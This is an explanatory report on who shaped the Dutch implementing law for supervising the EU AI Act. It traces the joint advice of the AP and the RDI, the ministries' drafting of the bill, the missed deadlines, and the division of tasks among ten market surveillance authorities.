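# Who steered the Netherlands' implementation of EU AI Act supervision

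## What the Netherlands had to decide, and who took part

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. They bind companies and public bodies in every member state directly, so national parliaments do not have to copy them into national law. But each member state must name the authorities that will investigate and punish breaches, and give them the legal powers to do so.

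The Netherlands needs an implementing bill to set up supervision under the AI Act, the Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie. Two supervisors advised the government on the system from November 2023: the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the independent data protection authority, and the Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur (RDI), the inspectorate that supervises telecoms and radio equipment. The government published a draft of the bill on 20 April 2026. According to Conventus Law, a legal news site, the government wanted a "pure and low-burden" text with no substantive rules of its own unless strictly necessary, and did not use the limited room the AI Act gives states to add national requirements. That mostly left the government to decide who would supervise whom and how to fund the supervision.

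### Why a directly applicable law needs a Dutch one

A Dutch supervisor can use investigative and enforcement powers only if an act of parliament provides a basis for them. In *Vragen van het lid Rajkowski (VVD)* (Rajkowski and Beljaarts, 2024), Rajkowski, a member of the House of Representatives for the liberal party VVD, asked whether the state could act against harmful AI before the AI Act applied in full. Beljaarts, then Minister of Economic Affairs, replied that the Act's bans would apply from February 2025, but that member states had six more months to arrange supervision. In the meantime, he said, a breach would be unlawful and anyone affected could go to the civil courts. A supervisor could step in only once it had been designated by or under an act of parliament, but it could then enforce the bans retroactively if necessary.

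Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has banned building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately gathering photographs of faces from the internet. The AP can already act against a company that does this if it processes personal data unlawfully under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The cabinet's letter to the House on the planned supervision, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (Tweede Kamer, 2026), describes similar cases: the consumer and markets authority ACM can act against algorithms that mislead consumers, and the RDI can look into algorithms that affect the stability of telecom networks. But none of the three can open an investigation or impose a fine under the AI Act itself until the implementing law is in force. Article 99 of the Act also requires each state to lay down its own rules on penalties, within the Act's limits.

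### The kinds of AI to supervise

The AI Act sets stricter rules for riskier uses. The categories in the table follow the cabinet's letter to the House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer). The dates include the changes in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act from 27 July 2026.

| Part of the Act | What it covers | Everyday example | Applies from |
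|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Uses so harmful that the Act bans them | Indiscriminate scraping of photographs of faces | 2 February 2025 |
| Annex I (high risk) | AI in products that EU law already regulates | A safety component in a lift | 2 August 2028 |
| Annex III (high risk) | AI in eight fields of use | Software that assesses pupils | 2 December 2027 |
| Transparency duties | Telling people that they are dealing with AI or AI-made content | A council's chatbot that must make clear it is a machine | 2 August 2026 |
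| General-purpose models | Models that can serve many different applications | The model behind ChatGPT | August 2025 |

The rules for high-risk AI were originally due to apply from August 2026 for Annex III systems and August 2027 for Annex I systems. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

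Annex I has two sections. The AI Act's requirements apply directly only to products in Section A, such as toys and medical devices, for which product law already requires an outside conformity assessment. For Section B, which includes rail and aviation, the European Commission has to work the requirements into separate product rules. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B three months after the Dutch draft assigned machinery to two existing inspectorates.

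Annex III is broader and harder to assign to supervisors. It lists about thirty specific uses of AI in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Many of these uses fall partly or wholly outside the remit of any existing supervisor. Software that screens job applicants, for instance, can be used in any sector.

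### What the state must arrange, and what EU law settles

The *Article 70* page of the European Commission's online AI Act lists the basic duties. Each state must designate at least one market surveillance authority, which investigates and enforces. It can designate several, but one must be the single point of contact for the Commission and the public. Each state also needs at least one notifying authority, which decides which outside assessors are fit to issue the certificates that some high-risk systems require. The state must give its authorities enough money and enough permanent staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights.

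EU member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their market surveillance authorities. The European Commission can open an infringement procedure, the formal process for pursuing a state that breaks EU law, against any state that missed the deadline. The Dutch draft bill appeared more than eight months after the deadline.

An earlier deadline, 2 November 2024, applied to the list of fundamental rights authorities. These are existing bodies that protect rights under EU law, such as the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, the Dutch human rights and equal treatment institute. The state only has to identify them and publish the list, which the Dutch government did in autumn 2024. The European Commission's *Article 77*, in its wording from before the Omnibus, allowed such a body to demand documents about a high-risk Annex III system. If the documents were not enough, the body could ask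 the market surveillance authority to have the system tested. Since the Omnibus, rights bodies must request the documents from the market surveillance authority, which has to get them from the company where necessary. If a state has not designated a market surveillance authority, its rights bodies therefore have no authority to which they can send these requests.

The Act settles much of who supervises what through defaults set out in the European Commission's *Article 74*. The authority that already supervises an Annex I product also supervises the AI in it. The financial supervisor oversees high-risk AI that a bank or insurer uses in direct connection with its financial services. A member state may depart from either default if it ensures coordination, but the Dutch cabinet saw no reason to.

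States have less choice over who supervises AI in policing, migration, border control, the courts and elections. They must designate their data protection authority or another body that meets the independence conditions in the EU's directive on police data. It would be hard for an inspectorate that works under a minister to meet those conditions, which made the AP an obvious candidate. Supervision must never interfere with the courts' judicial work.

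The Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. Since the Omnibus, the AI Office alone also supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. If a national authority suspects a breach by the provider of such a system, it must send a request through the single point of contact, and the AI Office has four months to say whether it will act.

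The Netherlands still had to find supervisors for most of Annex III, for the bans and for the transparency duties, and to choose its point of contact. It also had to decide who would coordinate so many authorities. Article 74 obliges states to facilitate coordination, but the Act does not establish a "coordinating supervisor", so the Dutch had to define that role themselves.

### The two supervisors

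The AP takes part through its Directie Coördinatie Algoritmes (DCA), a department older than the AI Act. The coalition agreement of 15 December 2021 promised a supervisor to ensure that algorithms were checked for transparency, discrimination and arbitrariness. A year later the State Secretary for the Interior set out how the AP would do this, in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2022). The work started in January 2023 with €1 million for the first year, rising to €3.6 million a year by 2026.

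The algorithm supervisor had a modest remit. Computable, a Dutch IT trade publication, reported that State Secretary Alexandra van Huffelen and the AP had agreed that it would identify and analyse risks that cross sectors, and help existing supervisors without getting in their way. Its job also included joint guidance on how to interpret the rules. Computable reported that the department had 15 staff at its official launch. Some in the House thought "algorithm supervisor" was too ambitious a title. Leijten (2023), in *Motie van het lid Leijten*, argued that the AP would have to function as an "expertise centre" instead, and noted that the State Secretary was managing expectations because means were limited.

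The RDI is part of the Ministry of Economic Affairs. Under the cabinet's plan for biometric systems, the minister would formally be the notifying authority, but RDI officials would do the work. The inspectorate also has long supervised products, including radio equipment, which is one of the Annex I product groups.

The government asked the Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur (RDI) and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) for joint advice, the RDI as chair of an existing working group of supervisors on AI and the AP as coordinating algorithm supervisor. Their *3e advies toezichtsstructuur AI-verordening* (2024), the last of three advisory reports, recalls these roles. The Ministry of Economic Affairs, which led on the bill, also funded part of the preparatory work of its two main advisers. It gave the RDI and the AP's DCA €3.1 million between them in 2024 to prepare for AI Act supervision,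 according to the minister's answer in Rajkowski and Beljaarts.

### The ministries, the House and the Council of State

The Ministry of Economic Affairs has led the drafting throughout. The draft *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie* identifies its minister as the responsible minister ("Our Minister"). But the ministry could not act alone. Its State Secretary, Aerdts, wrote to the House in April 2026 on behalf of colleagues at six other ministries as well: the Interior, Justice and Security, Finance, Social Affairs, Health, and Infrastructure.

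Two of those six, the Ministry of the Interior and the Ministry of Justice and Security, had a larger part than the rest. Interior leads on the government's own use of algorithms and is responsible for policy on the DCA. Its State Secretary had written to the House about the government's use of algorithms in an earlier letter, the *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2022), of 7 October. In the *Beslisnota bij Kamerbrief opschaling DCA bij de AP (algoritmetoezichthouder)* (2023), Interior officials asked their State Secretary to approve new tasks for the DCA, after working on the text with Economic Affairs, Justice and the AP. Justice was involved because it is responsible for legal protection, and it also checks the legislative quality of bills. The supervisors addressed their advice to ministers or state secretaries at Interior, Justice and Economic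 Affairs.

The House of Representatives can question ministers, pass motions, and amend or reject bills. Its standing committee on Digital Affairs discussed AI supervision while the AI Act was still a Commission proposal. In the Vaste commissie voor Digitale Zaken's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2021), VVD members asked whether one central supervisor might prevent gaps and fragmentation, and which one the cabinet had in mind. The ministers answered that one authority would have to coordinate, and that they were still considering which. They mentioned the AP and a specialist body as possible supervisors for AI in law enforcement. Economic Affairs planned a round table with supervisors and experts that autumn.

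The Council of State advises the government on legislation. Its opinions are not binding, but the government cannot send a bill to the House without one. A separate division of the Council is one of the country's highest administrative courts, so the Council also has its own interest in how the state supervises AI in the courts.

### From draft to law

The implementing bill has to pass through these steps:

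1. Officials at Economic Affairs draft the bill and an explanatory memorandum.
2. The ministry puts the draft online for comment, in this case for six weeks from 20 April 2026. EU implementing laws do not require this. Officials at the ministry's Directie Digitale Economie, its directorate for the digital economy, thought it desirable because of the public attention to AI.
3. In parallel, every intended market surveillance authority carries out an implementation test, a formal assessment of whether it can do the work and at what cost. The AP also gives legislative advice, the Ministry of Justice and Security reviews the drafting, and the advisory board on regulatory burden and the Council for the Judiciary each assess the text.
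4. The ministry revises the bill and takes it to the Council of Ministers, which decides whether to send it to the Council of State.
5. The Council of State gives its opinion, and the ministry revises the bill again.
6. The government submits the bill to the House, but only once it has found money to cover all the costs.
7. The House debates the bill, can amend it, and votes. The Senate can then only accept or reject it.
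8. The government publishes the law and brings it into force. At that point the authorities have their formal task and the powers that go with it.

Parliament gets its first binding say on the bill only after ministers have settled the text and arranged the funding. Before that, members can ask questions and pass motions, and the intended supervisors can object in their tests of the draft.

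## The supervisors design the system, 2023 to 2024

Work on the Dutch system started before the AI Act was final. In March 2023 State Secretary Van Huffelen met seven supervisors that deal with digital matters, among them the AP, the RDI and the two financial supervisors. That May, Van Huffelen told the Tweede Kamer, the House of Representatives, that they wanted a structure that left no gaps and kept them from hindering each other. Van Huffelen added that no supervisor could overrule another on algorithms. Where two had powers over the same system, they had to agree between themselves.

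By the autumn, Van Huffelen and Adriaansens, then Minister of Economic Affairs, had asked the AP and the RDI for joint advice on supervising the AI Act. Both stood to gain tasks, staff and influence from the structure they were about to design. Their existing roles made them practical choices, but nobody without a stake in the outcome drew up an alternative.

### How the other supervisors took part

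More than twenty inspectorates and other supervisors sat in the working group on AI. They developed the proposals in workshops with the AP and the RDI, and their directors regularly discussed the structure. Two bodies then approved each piece of advice before it went to the ministers: the Inspectieraad, which is the joint council of the national inspectorates, and the Algorithm and AI Chamber of the SDT, the digital supervisors' cooperation platform. The consumer and markets authority ACM, the financial markets authority AFM, the AP and the media authority had formed the SDT, and its AI Chamber was also open to other supervisors.

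| Advice | Inspectieraad approved | AI Chamber approved | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 November 2023 | 17 October 2023 | 26 October 2023 | Options for Annex III, who coordinates |
| 16 May 2024 | 1 May 2024 | 25 April 2024 | Annex III, the bans, fundamental rights authorities |
| 7 November 2024 | 8 October 2024 | 17 October 2024 | Annex I, transparency duties, cooperation |

These approvals only partly checked the advisers' self-interest, because the AP was a member of the SDT and the RDI chaired the working group, which came under the Inspectieraad. Still, the inspectorates for education, labour and justice supported a design that gave the AP parts of Annex III that they could have claimed themselves.

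### November 2023: two options for Annex III

Aleid Wolfsen, chair of the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), and Angeline van Dijk, inspector-general of the Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur (RDI), signed the two supervisors' first advice, *1e (tussen)advies toezichtstructuur AI Verordening* (2023). The advice gave only an outline because EU negotiators had not yet agreed on the AI Act.

They saw little to decide for products that EU law already regulated. Five inspectorates supervised those products and could supervise the AI in them as well. For Annex III they described two options, and ministers could choose between them field by field:

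- The nearest sector supervisor gets the powers. The Inspectorate of Education, for example, would supervise AI in education. This might require changes to the supervisor's role and remit.
- One broad authority gets the powers and draws on the sector supervisors' knowledge.

The supervisors noted that the Netherlands would need a broad authority in any case, because some uses of AI, such as controlling access to public services, had no obvious sector supervisor.

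The first advice also divided coordination between the RDI and the AP, and the later advices kept this division. The RDI would coordinate supervision of AI in products, and the AP would coordinate supervision of Annex III, where the main risks concern fundamental rights. Each would build up expertise for other supervisors to use. Neither would take over another supervisor's powers, and the authority responsible for a case would lead it.

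Van Huffelen and two fellow ministers discussed AI supervision with the seven digital supervisors on 1 December 2023. The AP and the RDI had hoped to deliver detailed advice in the first quarter of 2024, but it came in May.

### May 2024: the AP as the broad authority

In the second advice the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens and Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur chose the broad authority for most of Annex III. They proposed this division:

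| Annex III field | Sector supervisors involved | Proposed market surveillance authority |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | RDI | AP |
| Critical infrastructure | RDI and the transport inspectorate ILT | RDI or ILT, depending on the domain |
| Education | Inspectorate of Education | AP |
| Employment | Labour inspectorate | AP |
| Public benefits and services | Labour inspectorate and the inspectorate for taxes, benefits and customs | AP |
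| Credit scores and insurance premiums | AFM and the central bank DNB | AFM and DNB for financial services, AP for the rest |
| Emergency calls | Health and justice inspectorates | AP |
| Law enforcement and migration | Justice inspectorate | AP |
| Courts and elections | None | AP |

The AP would therefore supervise all or part of seven of the eight fields. The supervisors also proposed the AP for all the bans, because most of them are closely related to Annex III uses. They considered the AFM for manipulative or exploitative AI in financial services and recommended it in their final advice.

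The main argument for a broad authority was that market surveillance covers the whole supply chain. The Inspectorate of Education knows what happens in schools, but the company that makes a school's software may be outside the education sector. A market surveillance authority has to deal with that company, its importers and its distributors, and must be able to take the product off the market. It also has to judge risks to fundamental rights in general, while each sector inspectorate knows only some of them. To do this work, every sector inspectorate would have needed a wider remit, new powers and new AI specialists.

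Wolfsen made a similar case in RDI's *Supervision of AI systems requires collaboration and must be arranged quickly*, a joint statement from June 2024. He said companies that develop such AI often serve several sectors, so bringing the specialist knowledge together was efficient and would let the AP keep an overview.

### The case for sector supervisors

The employers' organisations VNO-NCW and MKB-Nederland opposed this design. The House's Digital Affairs committee had planned a round table on AI supervision for 10 October 2024. In *Positie Paper VNO-NCW en MKB-Nederland* (2024), the organisations argued that a supervisor can judge an AI application only if it knows the context, and that medicine, transport and education each require different knowledge. They wanted the government to strengthen the sector supervisors for Annex III and the bans, and to designate them as market surveillance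 authorities where necessary. The AP would cooperate within its existing mandate when a system processed personal data.

The employers also wanted to separate the DCA from the AP. They accepted the need for a coordinator, but thought an independent one with more democratic control would pay more balanced attention to the risks and opportunities of AI.

The AP and the RDI agreed that sector supervisors understood the use of AI in their fields best. The employers did not explain how an education or labour inspectorate would supervise a software company that sells to many sectors. Their proposal also could not cover all of Annex III, because some uses had no sector supervisor and the AI Act requires an independent authority for policing, migration and the courts. The choice was therefore narrower than either side's general argument and mainly concerned education, employment, emergency calls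 and some public services.

In those fields the case for the AP was plausible but incomplete. The supervisors said that designating many authorities would cost more, but they gave no estimate for either option. The second advice also acknowledges that market surveillance was a new role for the AP and worked differently from data protection, so the choice was between preparing one organisation for that work and preparing several.

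The supervisors argued that financial supervision and AI supervision would fit together well only if the same authority did both. The AI Act itself points to the financial supervisors, and it treats some of its requirements as met when a bank complies with financial law. It makes no such provision for schools or employers in general, although one could make the same argument for education or labour.

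The two advisers emphasised different parts of the same plan when they addressed the House. The RDI, in its *Position Paper rondetafelgesprek over toezicht en normuitleg AI*, asked members to put the sector supervisor first, because it could best weigh the risks. Its examples were financial institutions, medical devices and traffic management, where the joint advice left supervision with existing bodies. The AP, in *Bouwen aan de waardengedreven inzet van AI-systemen* (2024), drew attention to the proposal to make it the market surveillance authority in many fields. A member who read only the RDI's paper could easily have missed how much of Annex III would go to the AP.

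### Who would protect fundamental rights

The second advice also proposed the AP and the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, the human rights institute, as fundamental rights authorities. As a rights authority, the AP could ask the market surveillance authority to act, but for most of Annex III the AP would itself be the market surveillance authority. The supervisors noted in a footnote that the AP would have to take account of these two roles in its internal organisation.

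The College voor de Rechten van de Mens accepted its role with conditions. In its *Position Paper Grondrechtentoezicht AI* (2024), it asked for extra money, a check on whether its legal mandate was sufficient, and a clear division of tasks with the AP. It also wanted to look for risks itself, through research and public information, and not just respond to reports.

### November 2024: the transparency duties

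Monique Verdier, the AP's vice-chair, and Van Dijk signed the final advice on 7 November 2024. There was a new cabinet by then, and they addressed the advice to Minister Beljaarts of Economic Affairs and State Secretaries Szabó, for digitalisation, and Struycken, for legal protection.

The largest new task the supervisors assigned was supervision of the transparency duties. These duties cover chatbots, AI-made content such as deepfakes, and systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric features. The supervisors compared dividing the work among the authorities for Annexes I and III with giving as much of it as possible to one authority.

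They preferred one authority because many of these systems are not high-risk. A program that summarises texts or generates images may fall under neither annex, or people may use it in several Annex III fields. If the Netherlands divided the work along the lines of the annexes, it would still need another authority for the systems left over. The duties also have a different purpose, which is to protect people from deception and preserve trust in information, while the high-risk rules mainly require companies to control risks in their products.

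These are good reasons to choose a single authority, but most would apply equally to an authority other than the AP. For the AP, the supervisors argued that the work fitted its proposed role in Annex III, and that the rules on emotion recognition and biometric sorting were close to data protection law. They did not compare the AP with another single candidate, such as the ACM, which already supervised online platforms and misleading practices towards consumers. They mentioned this overlap, and a similar one with the media authority, as a reason for close cooperation. They made an exception for financial institutions, whose chatbots and generated content the AFM and DNB would supervise.

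### What coordination was to mean

The supervisors asked for the implementing bill to include a coordination task, which the AP and the RDI would share. In practice, the task would have five parts.

**Cooperation agreements.** The bill would provide a legal basis for one agreement among all the supervisors and for others between pairs of them. The AI Act and EU market surveillance law already contain rules on cooperation between market surveillance and fundamental rights authorities. But those rules largely don't cover sector supervisors such as the Inspectorate of Education, so they needed a basis in Dutch law. The agreement among all the supervisors would cover overlapping powers, the interpretation of terms and the handling of disagreements. It could also prevent two supervisors from asking a company for the same information.

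Supervisors would need legal permission to tell each other about incidents, risks and current investigations. They would still have to protect personal data and trade secrets, and financial law would limit what the AFM and DNB could share.

The RDI would help product supervisors with difficult technical questions, and the AP would contribute knowledge of fundamental rights. The two would coordinate expertise on general-purpose models.

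**Cases that cross product domains.** Dutch inspectorates divide supervision by product, but a problem with AI can involve more than one of them. For instance, the labour inspectorate supervises machines for professional use, while the food and consumer product authority NVWA supervises food safety. If faulty AI in a professional machine makes food unsafe, it is unclear which of them is responsible. The supervisors wanted the RDI to have the power to take up such cases, in consultation with the other inspectorates. They left open whether the RDI would enforce the rules itself or together with other inspectorates. This power went further than the facilitating role the RDI had in the first advice.

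The AP and the RDI would run a joint secretariat to prepare the Dutch contribution to the European AI Board, where member states and supervisors discuss how to apply the Act consistently. The supervisors wanted a legal basis for the secretariat too, so that all of them would have a say.

### A faulty system in nearly every secondary school

The AP and the RDI used an example to explain why supervisors had to coordinate. In the example, nearly all Dutch secondary schools use the same high-risk AI system to assess pupils' performance, but the system does not meet the AI Act's product requirements and may discriminate against some pupils.

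Under the proposed division, the AP would be the market surveillance authority. It could order the producer to recall and repair the system, and could restrict its sale and use until it was repaired. That would protect pupils from unfair assessments, but almost every secondary school would lose its assessment system at the same time, perhaps in the middle of a school year.

The Inspectorate of Education would know what this meant for schools, but it would not supervise the producer under the AI Act. The supervisors therefore wanted the AP and the inspectorate to work out the intervention together, so that teaching could continue while the producer corrected the system or schools stopped using it. A cooperation agreement could require the AP to warn the inspectorate in time and discuss the planned measure with it. It could also set out a procedure for disagreements.

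The advice does not specify what would happen if the two still disagreed. Since coordination left each supervisor's powers intact, the AP would presumably still decide about the product. The inspectorate could object and suggest alternatives, but it could not veto the decision.

### Warnings about money and deadlines

Van Dijk repeatedly presented cooperation as a condition for both safety and innovation. In the June 2024 statement, Van Dijk said that supervisors had to work with developers and users of high-risk AI, and that companies could ask the RDI whether the rules applied to them. Van Dijk also cited the RDI's work on regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test AI under a supervisor's guidance. In November, in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Final opinion on supervision of AI* (2024), Van Dijk described the wide participation as a joint commitment to bringing AI into society safely.

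Verdier signed the final advice, but Wolfsen spoke for the AP in both press releases. In November Wolfsen referred to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities and had called for them to have a prominent role in enforcing the AI Act. That supported the AP's position, although the EDPB's own members would gain the tasks.

The two press releases also differed in emphasis, although the proposed division of Annex III had hardly changed. In June the AP and the RDI said plainly that the AP should largely supervise high-risk AI without a CE marking, the label on products that meet EU requirements. In November they stressed that this supervision could align with existing roles.

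The supervisors insisted on adequate funding throughout. In the second advice, they said that if the minister adopted the proposed division of tasks, he and the supervisors would have to agree on funding before the work began, including for sector supervisors that would not become market surveillance authorities. In the final advice, Verdier and Van Dijk repeated that the plan would work only with enough staff and money. They could not yet say how much Annex I would require, partly because it was unclear how many companies each inspectorate would have to supervise.

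According to Rajkowski and Beljaarts, Economic Affairs provided €3.1 million for preparation in 2024, which went to only two of the supervisors involved, the RDI and the AP. The DCA's budget for algorithm supervision also doubled that year, to €2 million, according to Van Huffelen's December 2023 letter to the Tweede Kamer. But it was still undecided who would pay for supervision under the AI Act itself. The RDI told the Tweede Kamer that each ministry normally funds its own supervisors, and suggested that central funding might suit a task that crosses so many sectors. The AP told members that its funding already lagged far behind the country's digitalisation.

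The final advice appeared five days after the deadline for naming the fundamental rights authorities and less than three months before the first bans would apply. Verdier and Van Dijk asked the government to prioritize designating market surveillance authorities, especially for the bans; notifying the Commission of the rights authorities that month; and creating the legal basis for cooperation and data sharing. They left incident reports and the details of the secretariat for later.

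The ministers did not have to follow any of this. Economic Affairs was already leading a separate process within the cabinet to advise the minister and the Council of Ministers. Officials described it in Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Akkoord gevraagd op deelname van Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur aan rondetafelgesprek Tweede Kamer* (2024), a note asking the minister to let Van Dijk attend the House's round table. They wrote that the members' questions would be welcome input for the cabinet's work.

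## The ministries turn the advice into a bill, November 2024 to April 2026

On 8 November 2024, one day after the AP and the RDI signed their final advice, the government told the House of Representatives that the legislative process would probably run past the EU deadline of 2 August 2025 (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2024). The Digital Affairs committee had asked whether supervision would be in order by February 2025, when the first bans took effect. Szabó, State Secretary for digitalisation at the Interior Ministry, replied for the ministers of Economic Affairs and Justice as well.

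Szabó gave two reasons. The ministries needed extra time to decide carefully how to arrange supervision, in consultation with everyone involved, and the bill then had to go through compulsory consultations and tests. The AI Act also affects many existing laws, so many ministries and supervisors had a say. The cabinet had anticipated the problem and had argued unsuccessfully for longer deadlines during the EU negotiations.

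### Seventeen months, three cabinets' worth of ministers

The final advice was addressed to Beljaarts at Economic Affairs, Szabó at the Interior and Struycken at Justice, but none of them still held those posts when the draft bill appeared. Szabó told the House that the cabinet wanted to choose the supervisors as soon as possible so that they could prepare while the bill was still pending. Struycken's ministry was one of the three that led the work, but Szabó answered the House on its behalf.

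The cabinet fell in June 2025 and stayed on as a caretaker. Karremans succeeded Beljaarts, and Van Marum succeeded Szabó. On 21 August 2025, nineteen days after the deadline, Van Marum wrote to the House in response to an AP report on AI risks. He said that the cabinet was preparing both the supervision and the bill and that the House would hear more in the autumn, but he did not mention that the deadline had passed (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025).

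Karremans spoke about the AI Act in the House on 2 September 2025, but the question of who would enforce it did not come up. In a motion, PVV member Valize called on the government to press in Brussels for a two-year pause in the rules for general-purpose models and high-risk AI. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Formele Telecomraad d.d. 6 juni 2025*, Karremans called the motion premature. Entrepreneurs had told him their problem was that some terms were vague, which a pause would not fix. He did not rule out supporting a pause later. In the meantime, he wanted a help desk where companies could ask whether a product complied, and he was working with the supervisors on regulatory sandboxes.

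On 29 September 2025 the government promised to inform the House once the cabinet had decided on supervision. This was a weaker commitment than Van Marum's, because it no longer named a season. The cabinet did not decide that autumn. Karremans and Van Marum were both still in office on 12 January 2026, when they sent the House a joint letter about another digital policy issue (Karremans and van Marum, 2026). A new cabinet then took over, and in March the AP called on the government to speed up.

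State Secretary Willemijn Aerdts kept the September promise on 20 April 2026. In the letter from the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat (2026), Aerdts wrote that the cabinet had chosen to design the supervision carefully, taking into account how the supervisors wanted to work. It had accepted that the law would probably take effect later than the AI Act required. Aerdts added that the EU was likely to postpone some of the Act's rules.

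Szabó had presented the delay as unavoidable, whereas Aerdts presented it as the result of a choice. Szabó had predicted almost seven months before the cabinet fell that the Netherlands would miss the deadline, so political turnover cannot explain why it did. Turnover may explain part of the wait after the summer of 2025, though neither Van Marum nor Aerdts said so. The legal work was also considerable, because the draft amends nine existing laws, from the Telecommunications Act to the act on cableways. Two of the draft's articles were still blank in April 2026, including the one on when the law takes effect.

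### Who drafted it

The Directie Digitale Economie, part of the Directoraat-generaal Economie en Digitalisering at Economic Affairs, handled the file. Its officials prepared the letter to the House, which was meant to fulfil several earlier promises. Aerdts also signed it on behalf of the Interior and five other ministries. In an accompanying note, the Staten-Generaal's *Beslisnota bij Kamerbrief Inrichting toezicht op de naleving van de AI-verordening* (2026), the officials told Aerdts they would bring the bill back twice, first around the summer and again after the Council of State's opinion.

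The Interior ministry's own contribution is harder to isolate, because none of these documents attributes a particular choice about the supervisors to its officials. Together with Economic Affairs and Justice, it had commissioned the supervisors' advice and led the work on the structure. The draft has signature lines for the state secretaries for Digital Economy and Sovereignty and for the Interior, so the Interior shares political responsibility for the bill. One article also requires the Interior minister to maintain the list of fundamental rights authorities.

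Most of what the Interior Ministry's state secretaries told parliament concerned the government as a user of AI. In May 2025 Szabó answered questions from the Senate's standing committee on digitalisation about the public register of government algorithms. All ministries had promised to register their high-risk AI by the end of 2025, and Interior staff checked each entry before publishing it. Three months later Van Marum told the House that he was considering making registration compulsory. This work prepares public bodies for the AI Act but has little to do with who supervises them.

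### Ten market surveillance authorities

The cabinet proposed ten authorities. Some law firms count eight, because they leave out the two that would supervise only the courts. The table follows the areas in Aerdts's letter.

| Authority | Proposed area |
|---|---|
| AP | Most of Annex III, the bans and the transparency duties, with exceptions for financial institutions |
| RDI | Radio equipment and part of critical infrastructure |
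| ILT (transport inspectorate) | Recreational craft, cableways and part of critical infrastructure |
| AFM (financial markets authority) | Credit scores, insurance premiums and transparency in the financial sector; manipulative or exploitative AI at financial institutions |
| DNB (central bank) | Credit scores, insurance premiums and transparency in the financial sector |
| NVWA (food and consumer product authority) | Toys, gas appliances, and machines and protective equipment for consumers |
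| NLA (labour inspectorate) | Lifts, pressure equipment, equipment for explosive atmospheres, and machines and protective equipment for professionals |
| IGJ (health inspectorate) | Medical devices, including those for laboratory tests |
| Procurator general at the Supreme Court | AI that most courts use in administering justice |
| Chair of the Council of State's Administrative Jurisdiction Division | AI that this division uses in administering justice |

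The draft *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie* differs from Aerdts's letter on DNB's role in supervising financial institutions. Aerdts wrote that the AFM alone would supervise the bans on manipulation and exploitation at these institutions, and that the AFM and DNB would both supervise transparency. The bill instead gives DNB a share in supervising the bans and no role in supervising transparency. The minister could later narrow DNB's role in the bans by regulation, but could not add a role in transparency that way, because the bill allows the minister only to limit a designation. Parliament or the ministry would have to change the bill's text to add that role.

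All the market surveillance authorities would set up one regulatory sandbox together. Each would advise on the systems it would supervise once they were on the market. If a system fell under several authorities, any of them could admit it but would have to inform the others. Companies would get legal and technical advice but no data or computing facilities, and the authorities could not suspend any rules. Each authority could limit its capacity and turn away applicants above that limit.

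### How closely the bill follows the advice

Aerdts told the House that the cabinet had largely adopted the supervisors' advice. That is accurate for the division of tasks, except for the courts, but the cabinet followed the advice less closely on the powers and agreements meant to hold the system together.

| Subject | Supervisors' advice | Draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| Products in Annex I | Five existing inspectorates | The same five |
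| Most of Annex III | AP | AP |
| AI in the courts | AP | Procurator general and chair of the Administrative Jurisdiction Division |
| Coordination | AP and RDI together | AP and the Minister of Economic Affairs, for whom the RDI does the work |
| Problems that cross product domains | RDI gets the power to take them up | No such power |
| Agreements with sector supervisors | A broad legal basis | A basis for sharing data only |
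| Secretariat for the European AI Board | A legal basis | No provision |
| AI supervision inside the AP | No separate board member | A separate board member whose consent is required |

The bill omits the power that the supervisors proposed giving the RDI over cases that span product domains. The RDI could coordinate, build up expertise and help the other authorities, but not enforce the rules outside its own areas. If faulty AI in a factory machine made food unsafe, the labour inspectorate and the NVWA would still have to work out between themselves who deals with it. The supervisors had also wanted the RDI to assess certification bodies that work across several product groups. The cabinet left this to the ministers already responsible for each group, and made Economic Affairs responsible only for the bodies that certify biometric systems.

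The RDI does become the single point of contact, but because the inspectorate belongs to the Ministry of Economic Affairs, the bill assigns that role and the RDI's part in coordination to the minister. This affects the balance between the two coordinators, because the minister would share the coordination task with the AP but could also set policy rules on how the AP cooperates, shares data, coordinates and takes part in the sandbox. The minister would first have to consult the Minister of Justice and Security, and could not set such rules for the AP's work on high-risk AI in policing, migration, justice and elections. The AP has no comparable influence over the minister, whereas the advice had described two supervisors working side by side.

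**Sector supervisors.** The bill requires the market surveillance authorities to sign a cooperation protocol, which must include agreements on how to interpret the AI Act's terms. It also lets them share information where their work requires it, and changes financial law so that the AFM and DNB can pass confidential information to the AP. The protocol does not cover supervisors without a formal role under the AI Act, such as the Inspectorate of Education. The bill only lets ministers authorise the exchange of data with them.

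That is a notable gap, because the supervisors had asked for a legal basis for this group. In their example of the faulty school system, only such an agreement would oblige the AP to consult the education inspectorate first. Aerdts called such agreements an obvious step. The AP and the inspectorate could still make one voluntarily, but under the draft neither could require the other to do so.

### The courts supervise themselves

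The cabinet kept the AP as supervisor for elections, as the supervisors had advised, but chose two judicial office-holders for the courts. Aerdts explained that the courts already knew these supervisors, and that supervision must not affect judicial independence. Both office-holders also appear on the government's list of fundamental rights authorities, along with the boards of two specialised appeal courts.

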